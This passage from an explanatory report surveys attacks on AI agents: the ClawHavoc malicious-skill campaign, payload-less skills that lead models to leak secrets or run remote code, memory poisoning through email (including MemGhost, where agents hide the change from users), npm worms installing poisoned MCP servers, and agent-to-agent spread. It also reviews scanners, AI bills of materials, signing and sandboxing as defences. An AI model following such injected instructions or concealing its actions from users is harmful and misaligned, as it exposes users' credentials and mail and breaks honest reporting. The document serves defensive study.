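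If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the package had been on npm for only two days when it became malicious. Its 1,643 total downloads, at 1,500 a week, also suggest it was only about a week old. Koi, however, describes it as a trusted part of developers' daily work.

### ClawHavoc: instructions that lead to malware

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant, required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Nobody verified the publisher's identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which also describes these requirements. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February.

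The skills were presented as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. A "Prerequisites" section in their documentation listed another program as required. For Windows, it linked to a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software could not scan. For macOS, it linked to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Criminals rent the program for $500 to $1,000 a month.

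These skill files contained directions to the malware instead of the malware itself. If a person follows the directions, the attack is ordinary deception and the agent's model plays no part. But an agent with permission to run commands might follow them on the person's behalf, and the attack then depends on the model following instructions in its context, as in tool poisoning.

Koi found six other malicious skills that used different methods. Two hid a command in the middle of a working search function. During a normal search, the command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to the attacker.

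Koi gave ClawHub's security team the full list for removal and published a skill that checks other skills against its database. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February the security organisation Antiy CERT had already attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The two organisations may have counted differently, for example in how they treated skills that were no longer available.

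None of these figures measures the number of victims. Download counts would estimate it even less reliably here than for postmark-mcp, because the attackers inflated their skills' downloads and ratings to rank above legitimate alternatives.

### How common are malicious skills?

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills in two other registries. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and system calls. They then manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and judged 157 to be malicious. One actor was responsible for more than half of these, and the registries removed all 157.

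Even this careful count is open to dispute. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They classified the other 62 as harmless, risky without malicious intent, or too unclear to judge.

Other researchers counted different things. *MalSkills* (2026) reports how many of its detector's findings two reviewers confirmed across seven registries. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) counts the warnings available on ClawHub itself. Yang, Ying and colleagues also collected the reports ClawHub published from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner.

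| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | Malicious after a sandbox test and manual review | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | Flagged by a detector and confirmed by reviewers | About 0.3% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Judged malicious by Koi | 11.9% |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | 26,502 on ClawHub | Labelled suspicious or malicious on the platform | More than 30% |
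| Yang, Ying and colleagues | 84,560 on ClawHub | "Do not install" recommendations from SkillSpector | 45.8% |

The two highest shares measure how often scanners issue warnings. Koi's figure comes from a small registry during a large campaign. The two lowest shares are better estimates of confirmed malicious skills, but both probably omit some, because the researchers manually checked only what their software had flagged.

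A few attackers can also produce a large number of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 of them from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and 86.3% of the skills used a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. When Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from this collection, 193 remained.

### Skills with no malicious code

A skill can be malicious without containing malware or even a link to it. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills that describe a harmful action in bureaucratic prose and leave the agent's model to write the code.

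One skill requires the agent to collect "ambient runtime configuration properties" and send them to a "visibility office". These properties are environment variables, where developers commonly store API keys. Another skill gives the attacker's network address as a series of numbers to join with dots, so a scanner that searches for addresses doesn't find one.

The researchers wrote 12 such skills. Six were designed to leak the environment variables, and six to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They paired each skill with 50 ordinary tasks, mostly programming, and ran the resulting 600 cases with three agents and three models. A leak counted only if the test server received all the targeted secrets, and remote code counted only if it ran. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for the complete leak, followed by the rate for running remote code.

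| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65%, 40% | 44%, 5% | 78%, 47% |
| GLM-5 | 57%, 52% | 38%, 3% | 63%, 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28%, 67% | 42%, 64% | 38%, 62% |

MiniMax-M2.7 leaked all the secrets less often than the other models, but in another 49% of cases it sent the attacker incomplete or harmless data. In one example, an agent took "ambient properties" to mean the computer's name and operating system.

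Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that more capable and better-aligned models are more vulnerable to this attack because they follow complicated rules better, but their results don't really support this. GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most secrets, but it ran remote code less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7. They also tested only three models, which is too few to establish a trend. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, the newest Claude models were the most resistant. Liu and Hu's study does show that an agent can turn harmless-looking prose into harmful code.

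These rates apply only once the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it into its context, so a real attacker would succeed less often overall.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also ran two scanners on the 12 skills. SkillScan looks for suspicious code and keywords, and LLM Guard uses a set of specialised classifiers. Neither flagged any of the skills, but SkillScan caught 62% and 92% of skills from two earlier attacks that included code, and LLM Guard caught 96% and almost 100%. However, the sample is small. A scanner that caught a fifth of such skills would still miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

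### Why scanners miss malicious prose

A code scanner typically looks for known patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. An instruction to send configuration properties to a visibility office contains no such pattern, and it becomes code only when the model acts on it. The same instruction could be legitimate in a skill that reports errors to the company's own monitoring system. To tell whether it is malicious, a scanner has to consider the skill's purpose and where the data goes.

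Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. On one set of skills that expressed the malicious behaviour in prose, the rule-based versions of two other scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8%. Adding a language model raised those rates to 96.8% and 64.5%, respectively.

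Malicious prose is not inherently undetectable. The two scanners that caught 0% of the payload-less skills did not use a general language model to reason about what each skill was for. A scanner that did might catch some of them, but neither study tested this.

Scanning code and text separately can miss an attack that uses both. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes skills whose instructions tell the agent to prepare a file, which a script in the same skill then loads. Each part can look harmless on its own. The best skill scanner in their tests caught 98.4% of skills with malicious code but did much worse on malicious instructions.

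Detectors that use language models also misjudge what they find. The most accurate detector in Yang, Ying and colleagues' test was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. Across three models, it failed to flag malicious skills 177 times. In 151 of those cases, it had identified the malicious content but classified it as harmless or irrelevant. False alarms often came from treating legitimate behaviour as malicious. For example, a detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key.

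### What registry review can achieve

With its best model, skill-vetter caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 0.3% are malicious, as in the *MalSkills* count, it would flag 279 of the 300 malicious skills and about 6,280 of the 99,700 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 20 flagged skills would be malicious. The real ratio could be higher or lower, since the harmless skills in the test were not a random sample from a registry.

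Yang, Ying and colleagues estimate that scanning with that configuration costs about a tenth of a cent per skill, or roughly $116 for the whole registry. Having people review the more than 6,500 flagged skills would cost more. Automatically blocking all of them would remove thousands of useful skills, while only displaying warnings would leave the decision to users.

Using several scanners doesn't settle which skills are malicious, because the scanners often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub as it grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. Of the 61,990 skills that all three of ClawHub's scanners had classified, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

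Xiong and Zhang then had two people review a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the sample to represent the pool of 276 skills it came from, they estimated that the scanner with a language model flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged 25%, and the rule-based scanner flagged 22%. These skills were not necessarily malicious, since the reviewers also counted other serious concerns. But the results show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

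Review is more useful once somebody has confirmed an attack. The registry can then remove the skill, suspend the account and search for copies, which should work well against campaigns like ClawHavoc that repeat one trick hundreds of times. Removing a skill from the registry doesn't uninstall it for users who already have it, so the registry or a security company also has to give them a way to check their installed skills.

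### Signing and version pinning

A digital signature lets software check that a file comes from the holder of a certain key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This protects users if an attacker without the key alters a package in transit or replaces it in the registry. But a valid signature doesn't show that the package is safe, since the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the line that copied every email.

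A signature tied to a verified company could have shown users that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark. But this works only if users know which publisher to expect and the software rejects packages from any other. Requiring a verified identity would also have made it harder to publish hundreds of ClawHavoc skills from a few anonymous accounts.

Version pinning fixes the exact version of a component that a company installs. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have automatically received the malicious update, version 1.0.16. Pinning would not have protected a company that first installed 1.0.16, because it would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning gives a company time to review an update before adopting it, but it also delays security fixes.

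Pinning covers only the files the company has fixed at a particular version. Koi's two skills with the hidden command fetched a new script from the attacker's server when they ran, so the attacker could change the script without publishing a new version. If a tool server runs on the supplier's computers, the company has no code to pin.

### Sandboxing

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that OpenClaw skills aren't isolated from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged into. A sandbox limits the damage by restricting which files, programs and network addresses a component can use. If the invoice assistant's currency converter can't read the folder with the SSH keys, malicious code in the converter can't steal them directly.

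Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute Claude Code's lower rates of running remote code to its restrictions on what the agent can execute. GLM-5's rate was 52% in OpenClaw but 3% in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7's fell only from 67% to 64%. If the restrictions alone explained the difference, MiniMax-M2.7's rate should have fallen sharply too, so the result probably also depends on how each model behaves in each agent. Leaks remained common in Claude Code, at 38 to 44%, because many legitimate tasks also require sending data over the network.

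The sandbox also has to cover whatever runs the malicious code. A user who pasted ClawHavoc's command into their own Terminal would have run it outside the agent's sandbox.

A sandbox has to let an email connector send email. In the postmark-mcp attack, the connector's code added a recipient to messages that Postmark's own service then delivered, so even a sandbox that allowed the connector to contact only Postmark would have let the copies through. Stopping them would have required a separate check of the final recipient list after the connector's code had run.

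## What can an AI bill of materials show about these attacks?

When the malicious version of postmark-mcp became known, any company whose agents sent email needed to know whether it had the package installed, and which version. A company with an inventory of its software, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM), could look this up. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to parts of an AI system that ordinary software doesn't have, such as models and training data.

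### From software to AI systems

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from other countries, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. The list is nested, because a component can contain other components. Each component's entry gives its name, producer, version, licence and dependencies, a hash of its executable file, and an identifier for looking it up in vulnerability databases. Other fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who created it and when.

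An SBOM should cover every component, including dependencies of dependencies. If a component isn't on the list, the company should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it doesn't affect them. CISA also wants authors to mark any missing value as either unknown or deliberately withheld.

An ordinary SBOM still applies to an AI system, since much of the system is software. But the system's behaviour also depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the data used to train the model and the settings it runs with, so an AIBOM records these too.

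CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and the standards body Ecma International has adopted it. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires each file to include the format name, CycloneDX, and the version of the specification it follows. Serial and version numbers for the inventory are optional, although a company would need something like them to compare inventories over time. Ecma International also lists specialised types of inventory, including ones for machine learning and online services.

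*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes what the formats record about AI. The machine-learning type of CycloneDX covers model cards (short documents on what a model is for and how it performs), training parameters, ethical considerations and the origin of the data. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, with fields that include a model's training settings, performance measurements, known limitations and licence. Most of this information describes how the model was made rather than what an agent reads once it is running.

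### Official guidance

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AIBOMs in May, following a more general outline in June 2025. The list has 50 elements in seven categories, which cover the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. For example, the Working Group recommends recording a model's producer, its version, a hash of its weights and any earlier model it was derived from.

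The list covers agents only briefly. "Tools used by the AI system" is one example of infrastructure software, and the description of data flows can include outside services and the protocols through which agents communicate. No element covers tool descriptions, system prompts or stored memories. The developers of the invoice assistant could therefore fill in the whole list, including the email connector, without recording the text that the connector puts into the model's context.

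The group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, which would help a company estimate the damage from a compromise. It recognised that autonomy is important but did not make it a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may treat it differently.

All of this is voluntary. CISA's July 2026 guidance creates no new requirements either, and adds no elements specific to AI. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the G7 list, though only a recommendation, could help organisations meet some obligations under the EU AI Act, which are binding once they take effect.

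### Inventories designed for agents

Researchers have proposed inventories that fill some of these gaps. *MCP Pitfall Lab* introduces the Semantic MCP-BOM, which records the full description and parameter schema of each tool on an MCP server. It also labels risky parameters, such as an email's recipient. For each tool, it records whether the tool reads protected data or sends data out, what checks limit its use, and whether it keeps a log.

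To test it, the researchers built three servers, each in a version with mistakes and a repaired one, and ran an automatic checker on the inventories. The checker looked for four kinds of mistake, such as a description containing a standing instruction to send messages somewhere, or a recipient field that accepts any address. It found none of the 12 mistakes when the inventory listed only components, and still none when schemas were added. With the full inventory, it found all 12.

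The zeros are less informative than they look, because the checker's rules needed information that the smaller inventories left out. For example, a schema can show that a field accepts any text, but not that the field controls where confidential email goes. The full inventory also led the checker to flag 9 of the 12 cases that had no mistake, so a company would have to review many legitimate tools to find the bad ones.

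The researchers also calculated a risk score from each inventory:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage).

Exposure is a weighted count of a server's sensitive features, and control coverage is the fraction of that exposure that has protection. Residual risk is the exposure left unprotected. The repairs left the document-handling server's exposure at 18 but raised its coverage from 0.125 to 0.7, so its residual risk fell from 18 × 0.875 = 15.75 to 18 × 0.3 = 5.4. But the success rate of the researchers' attacks on the server rose from 8.3% before the repairs to 25% after them.

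That comparison used only 36 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. On the other two servers, both the score and the success rate fell. Still, the researchers chose the score's weights by hand, and these results don't suggest that a company could read the score as the probability of a successful attack.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) instead starts with what the agent has authority to do. Its inventory records how independently the agent acts, what each tool may change, how broad its credentials are, what it remembers and for how long, which actions need a person's approval, and which events it logs. The inventory refers to existing SBOMs and AIBOMs for packages and models.

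Dutta and Moharir filled in this inventory for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and Cline. They made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their comparison program identified all 33. Since they edited the inventories and not the agents, this shows that a program can compare two well-structured files. They didn't test whether a company's inventory would be updated every time its agent changed, which is probably harder to achieve.

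Dutta and Moharir also report that AgentRiskBOM made all the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM-like inventory and 20.9% for an AIBOM-like one. They counted a category as visible if the inventory had the fields they considered necessary for noticing it. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed AgentRiskBOM with these same risks in mind. Their scores for how well a company could reconstruct an incident are more useful. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and RAG agents 21.0, mostly because the agents lacked adequate logs and records of changes.

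Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would cover an agent's prompts, its initial memory and the servers it connects to. Chu has released a schema, a program that checks files against it, and 12 unit tests. Unit tests check that software behaves as intended, so they don't show whether the bill of materials would help during an attack.

### An entry for the email connector

An entry for the invoice assistant's email connector could look like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

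| Field | Value | Type of inventory that has the field |
|---|---|---|
| Name | invoice-mail | Ordinary SBOM |
| Publisher | Example Mail Ltd | Ordinary SBOM |
| Version | 2.4.0 | Ordinary SBOM |
| Package hash | 7c1e...a9 | Ordinary SBOM |
| Description hash | 40bd...17 | AgentRiskBOM |
| Permissions | Send email with attachments to any recipient, without approval | AgentRiskBOM |

The last line is useful before anything goes wrong, because a reviewer may ask why a connector that only needs to reach the accounts department can write to anyone.

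Suppose the publisher releases version 2.4.1, which copies every message to an attacker. The version and package hash change, while the description hash and permissions stay the same. A legitimate bug fix would produce the same pattern. A changed package hash with an unchanged version would be a much clearer warning, since it suggests somebody replaced the file.

Once a researcher reports that version 2.4.1 is malicious, the company can search its inventories to find every agent that uses it, including agents that another department built and the security team had forgotten. The company would still need its email logs to find out which invoices had left the company.

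The inventory is less helpful for the other three attacks.

| Attack on the invoice assistant | What an inventory can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The currency converter's description redirects invoices | Whether the description has changed since approval | Whether it was malicious when the company approved it |
| The handbook gives a false address for the auditor | That the assistant searches the handbook, and how far the company trusts it as a source | Which page is false |
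| The assistant's memory holds a false preference | That the assistant has a long-term memory, and whether it logs what it saves | Whether the clerk ever stated the preference |
| An update makes the email connector copy messages | The new version, and which agents have it | What the new code does |

In the first attack, the email connector's entry is correct in every detail, so an investigator would have to check the entries for all the other tools too. An inventory that stored the converter's whole description would be more useful than one that stored only a hash, because an attacker could defeat a search for the hash of a known malicious description by adding a single space. With the full text, the company could search for the attacker's address or a telltale phrase.

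An inventory could list the handbook as a database that the assistant uses, but the handbook's hash would change with every legitimate correction. The inventory can usefully record the source's level of trust instead, and AgentRiskBOM has a field for this. If the entry showed that incoming supplier email was in the same index as the handbook, a reviewer could spot the route before an attacker used it.

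Memory changes even more often. Suppose the assistant starts with an empty memory, and the inventory contains its hash. A month later, the memory holds the clerk's preference for totals in euros and the supplier's false claim about copies. The hash is still accurate for the empty memory, but it covers neither later entry.

### Components that the inventory misses

For the malicious connector, all of this assumes that the inventory lists the component. CISA's guidance allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, though it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A skill can consist entirely of written instructions, so an SBOM could omit a skill like those in the ClawHavoc campaign and still meet the guidance. CISA also defines the component hash as the hash of an executable file, so the definition doesn't cover a page of instructions.

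The inventory also omits any package that an assistant finds and installs during a task, unless the company updates the inventory while the assistant works. Without those updates, a component's absence from the inventory does not mean that the company is safe.

If the currency converter runs on its supplier's computers, the company can record the server's address and hash the descriptions it sends, but it has no copy of the code to hash. Under CISA's rules, it would mark the code's hash as unknown. The supplier could then replace the program without any change to the company's entry. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that exchanging a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both supplier and customer.

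The inventory may also be wrong. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that SBOM generators often produce different results from the same software. Pepe and colleagues rated 91% of 124 fields as perfect or good in a preliminary test of their own generator on eight projects. The generator reliably copied structured data, such as training settings, but it used a language model for descriptive fields, and the language model sometimes invented details. Information about a model's limitations was often missing from the project's files.

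A mistaken description of a model's purpose may do little harm, but a permissions field that wrongly lists the connector as limited to company addresses could lead a reviewer to approve something dangerous. Dutta and Moharir accept that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations, and an attacker who publishes a tool has no reason to provide them.

### Signed and continuously updated inventories

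Supporters of AIBOMs can reply that many of these gaps come from treating the inventory as a document written once. If software updated the inventory continuously and signed it after each update, it would include packages installed during a task, and nobody could edit it afterwards without detection.

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose a system that signs hashes of the training data, code, configuration and weights, and links each item to those that went into making it. If somebody alters the weights after training, the hash of the weights no longer matches the signed record. Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack such links, so an inventory in those formats can list a dataset and a model without proving that one produced the other. They also caution that by "trusted" they do not mean completely secure. Their data model has no specific object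 for a tool description or an agent's memory.

Radanliev and colleagues built software that extends CycloneDX 1.5 and records a model's state before it loads, while it runs and after it finishes. The software checks each dependency against public vulnerability databases and uses hashes to link the analysis results to the inventory. They report that 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct, that it reproduced earlier results with 98.7% fidelity, and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%.

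These figures are encouraging for keeping an inventory current, but they come from a simulated research environment running a model that predicts cancer outcomes. The evaluation measured completeness, vulnerability detection, reproducibility and computing overhead, and did not include poisoned tools, documents or memories.

The postmark-mcp attack better illustrates what such an inventory could do for an agent. By ThaiCERT's dates, the OSV database listed the malicious version nine days after it appeared. An inventory updated every minute would have recorded that version as soon as the company installed it, but checks against the database would have found no match until the listing was added. An alert could then have followed within minutes, whereas a company with a month-old inventory would not have known that it had the package. Continuous updating would have sped up the response but not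 prevented the first thefts.

Signing would not have helped during those nine days, because the company could have signed an accurate record of a malicious package. CISA adds that an SBOM's accuracy and completeness need checks beyond the signature.

A continuously updated inventory could protect against a tool description that changes after approval, as pinning does, if the software compares hashes before the model receives the new text. If the software only adds the new hash to the inventory, the company gets a precise record of when the attack began but doesn't prevent it.

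The software could record a new hash of the agent's memory after every write. The company would then know that the memory changed on Tuesday at 10:14, but not whether the change was the clerk's real preference or the supplier's false one. To tell them apart, the company would also need a record of each entry's source.

A remote server's supplier could also sign and regularly publish an inventory of the code it runs. This would help if the supplier were honest and somebody else had tampered with the server. A malicious supplier could publish an inventory of a harmless program and run a different one, unless the company could independently check the code on the server.

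CycloneDX plans to record behaviour as well as components in version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026 with Ecma's approval expected in December. This will include declared behaviour, such as which tools an agent may call and when it needs a person's approval, and observed behaviour. If the email connector were declared to send each message only to the recipient in the request, a record of an additional recipient would expose the malicious update before anyone had reported it.

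What an observed record shows depends on who produces it. CycloneDX suggests that an agent could produce the record itself, and a test suite or an independent assessor could verify it. The invoice assistant would be a poor source in this case, because its model receives only the result that the connector returns. The company's mail service would log the extra recipient, so the observed record would have to come from those logs.

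## How does one of these attacks lead to another?

An attack can pass from one of an agent's components to another, even though an inventory lists them separately. The invoice assistant might save a sentence from a supplier's email as a memory. A package might edit the assistant's memory file during installation, or connect the assistant to a new tool server. The assistant might also copy a false statement into a handbook that other assistants search. The later stages can continue after somebody has removed the first one.

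### From a tool result to a memory

The model receives each email the assistant reads as a tool result, so an attacker may need only the clerk's email address to plant a memory.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this with emails and calendar invitations. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. They first gave each agent a simulated working week of harmless messages to remember, then ran 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

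The 98% rate is high mostly because these agents try to save something from every message. The only two systems below 100%, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite content before storing it. OpenClaw, which saves more selectively, stored plain false facts only 8% of the time in Dash and colleagues' tests. The 60% may overstate how often the whole attack works, because Torres and colleagues describe it as the rate after the agent has retrieved the memory.

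The agents stored a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, an older benchmark, about as often as they stored the other malicious messages. But it took effect in later sessions at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the agents rarely retrieved it.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack cross-session stored prompt injection, after stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's script and later delivers it to other visitors. The paper's definition covers any stored data the agent may read again, including files and application records as well as memory.

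They built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance. After the first session, they discarded the conversation but kept everything the agent had stored, and then gave the agent a harmless request in a new session. They measured the attack in three stages:

complete success rate = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate.

On average across five models, the agent stored the malicious content in 77.4% of attempts (the write rate). Of the stored items, 86.3% entered the context of the new session (the incorporation rate), and 64.6% of those achieved the attacker's goal (the activation rate). The complete attack succeeded 41.9% of the time.

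Models with similar overall attack success rates can fail at different stages. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the content in only 37.0% of attempts, but it nearly always loaded the content again and then always acted on it, so the full attack succeeded in 34.6% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B stored the content in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it only 39.6% of the times it was loaded again, so the full attack succeeded in 28.4% of attempts. A stricter rule about what to save would help Llama a great deal. GLM-5.1 already refuses many of the writes, so it needs protection at the later stages.

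False facts succeeded far more often (73.6%) than attempts to change the agent's actions (35.5%) or its preferences between options (6.8%). A false address for the auditor would therefore probably work better than a false rule about which supplier to favour. Xie and colleagues write that the agent "receives the adversarial request" in the first session, which could include messages typed directly to it, so it is unclear whether their write rate applies to tool results.

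### Keeping the user from noticing

If a clerk sees the assistant say that it has saved a new address, the clerk can tell it to forget the address. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called MemGhost that is designed to prevent this. The attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't reveal this to the user, and behaves differently in a later session because of the memory.

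The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to write such emails by practising on an imitation agent. Emails scored higher when the imitation agent stored the false memory in a file it always loads, and when its reply to the user didn't mention the memory. The researchers then tested the trained model on 56 new cases, using a real mail server and inboxes that also contained harmless messages.

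The table separates emails the agent read in a scheduled background check from emails it read at the user's request. In the rows marked "must report", the user also told the agent to list what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | How the agent read the email | Saved the memory | Didn't reveal the attack | Behaved differently later | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
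| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | User request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | User request, must report | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | User request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | User request, must report | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

Five types of handwritten injection never achieved all three goals with either of these agents, so the training made a large difference. Asking for a report nearly eliminated the complete attack on OpenClaw, but the agent still saved the false memory in about two thirds of cases. The report only helps if the user reads it and has the entry deleted, and during a background check there may be no user present.

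The last stage was easier than it would be for a real attacker. Before the experiment, the researchers put 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. They also started with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter could not have stopped it. The preprint is unfinished in places, but the main risk does not depend on its exact rates. An agent can read an email, poison its own memory and report that the inbox is in order.

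### From a package to a memory file

If an agent keeps its memory in ordinary files, a package with permission to change those files can write a false entry directly, without getting the model to save it.

Cisco, the networking company, demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user asks the agent to set up a software project, and the agent offers to install the npm packages that the project requires. Once the user approves, npm automatically runs the malicious package's installation script, which has the user's own permissions. The script then makes three kinds of change outside the package:

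- It overwrites the memory file of every project. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt.
- It changes the global settings so that a hook, a command that runs automatically, adds text to the context before every prompt.
- It adds a line to the user's shell configuration that turns automatic memory back on at each launch, even if the user has disabled it.

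In the first test, the poisoned memory contained an instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it. In the second, which used a more harmful memory, the agent advised the user to put an API key directly into source code that others could read, and gave no security warning. These tests were a proof of concept by researchers. They show that the route works, but not how often a model would follow other instructions.

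Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it considers the user fully trusted, that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting their dependencies. The update gives a poisoned memory file less authority but doesn't stop a package from writing to it.

Anthropic's position is consistent with how operating systems usually treat a user's programs. But it means the defences against memory poisoning by email don't apply here. An agent could follow a perfect policy on what to remember and still load a false memory that it never wrote. *Bad Memory* (2026) also distinguishes an agent that alters its own memory from a package or skill that alters it from outside. Attackers have used this route outside the laboratory. The paper cites a report by the security company Snyk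 on malicious ClawHub skills that wrote to OpenClaw's memory file and to SOUL.md, which describes the assistant's persona.

### From a package to a poisoned tool

In February 2026, the security company Socket described an npm worm called SANDWORM_MODE. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, reports that the malicious packages had names similar to those of popular packages such as claude-code and supports-color. A developer who mistyped a name could install one by accident. The packages stole credentials, could replicate, and installed a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor.

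According to SC Media's report on Socket's research, the malware writes the server to a hidden folder with a harmless-sounding name, such as "dev-utils". The server offers three tools that supposedly index a project, check code and scan dependencies. The tools' descriptions contain instructions for the assistant to steal credentials without telling the user.

This attack starts in the supply chain and ends with tool poisoning in the narrow sense. The package's code can add the server without involving the model, but the theft through the tool descriptions works only if the model follows the instructions in them. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, models differed greatly in how often they followed such instructions.

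One likely reason for malware that already runs on the computer to steal through a language model is that the assistant normally reads files and uses credentials, so the assistant's activity looks less suspicious. The server is also separate from the package and can remain in place when the developer uninstalls the package.

Other malware changes the assistant's configuration without a poisoned description. The security company Tenable found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searches for the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex, and adds a hook that runs the malware whenever a session starts. Like the malicious email connector, this hook works without the model having to follow any instructions.

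### From one agent to others

Yang and colleagues describe a "Viral Agent Loop", in which agents spread an attack to one another. An agent reads malicious text and copies it into its output, such as a document, a message or a shared memory. Other agents read this output and make further copies. The attack can spread without a conventional software vulnerability, because each agent is only reading and writing text as its job requires.

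For the loop to continue, the agent must be able to write to a place that other agents read, and what it writes must preserve the malicious content. Another agent's search must then return the new text, and that agent must reproduce the content. A summary that omits the instruction to pass on the malicious content can still mislead its readers, but the chain may end there.

The attack tends to grow if each poisoned page leads, on average, to more than one new page. Suppose 20 agents retrieve each page before somebody deletes it, and 4% of them write another page with the same effect. Each page then leads to an average of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new ones, and the attack tends to die out. If 50 agents retrieve each page, it leads to an average of two new ones, and the number of poisoned pages doubles with each round. These figures are invented, but they show why finding and deleting a page early matters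 even if most agents ignore it.

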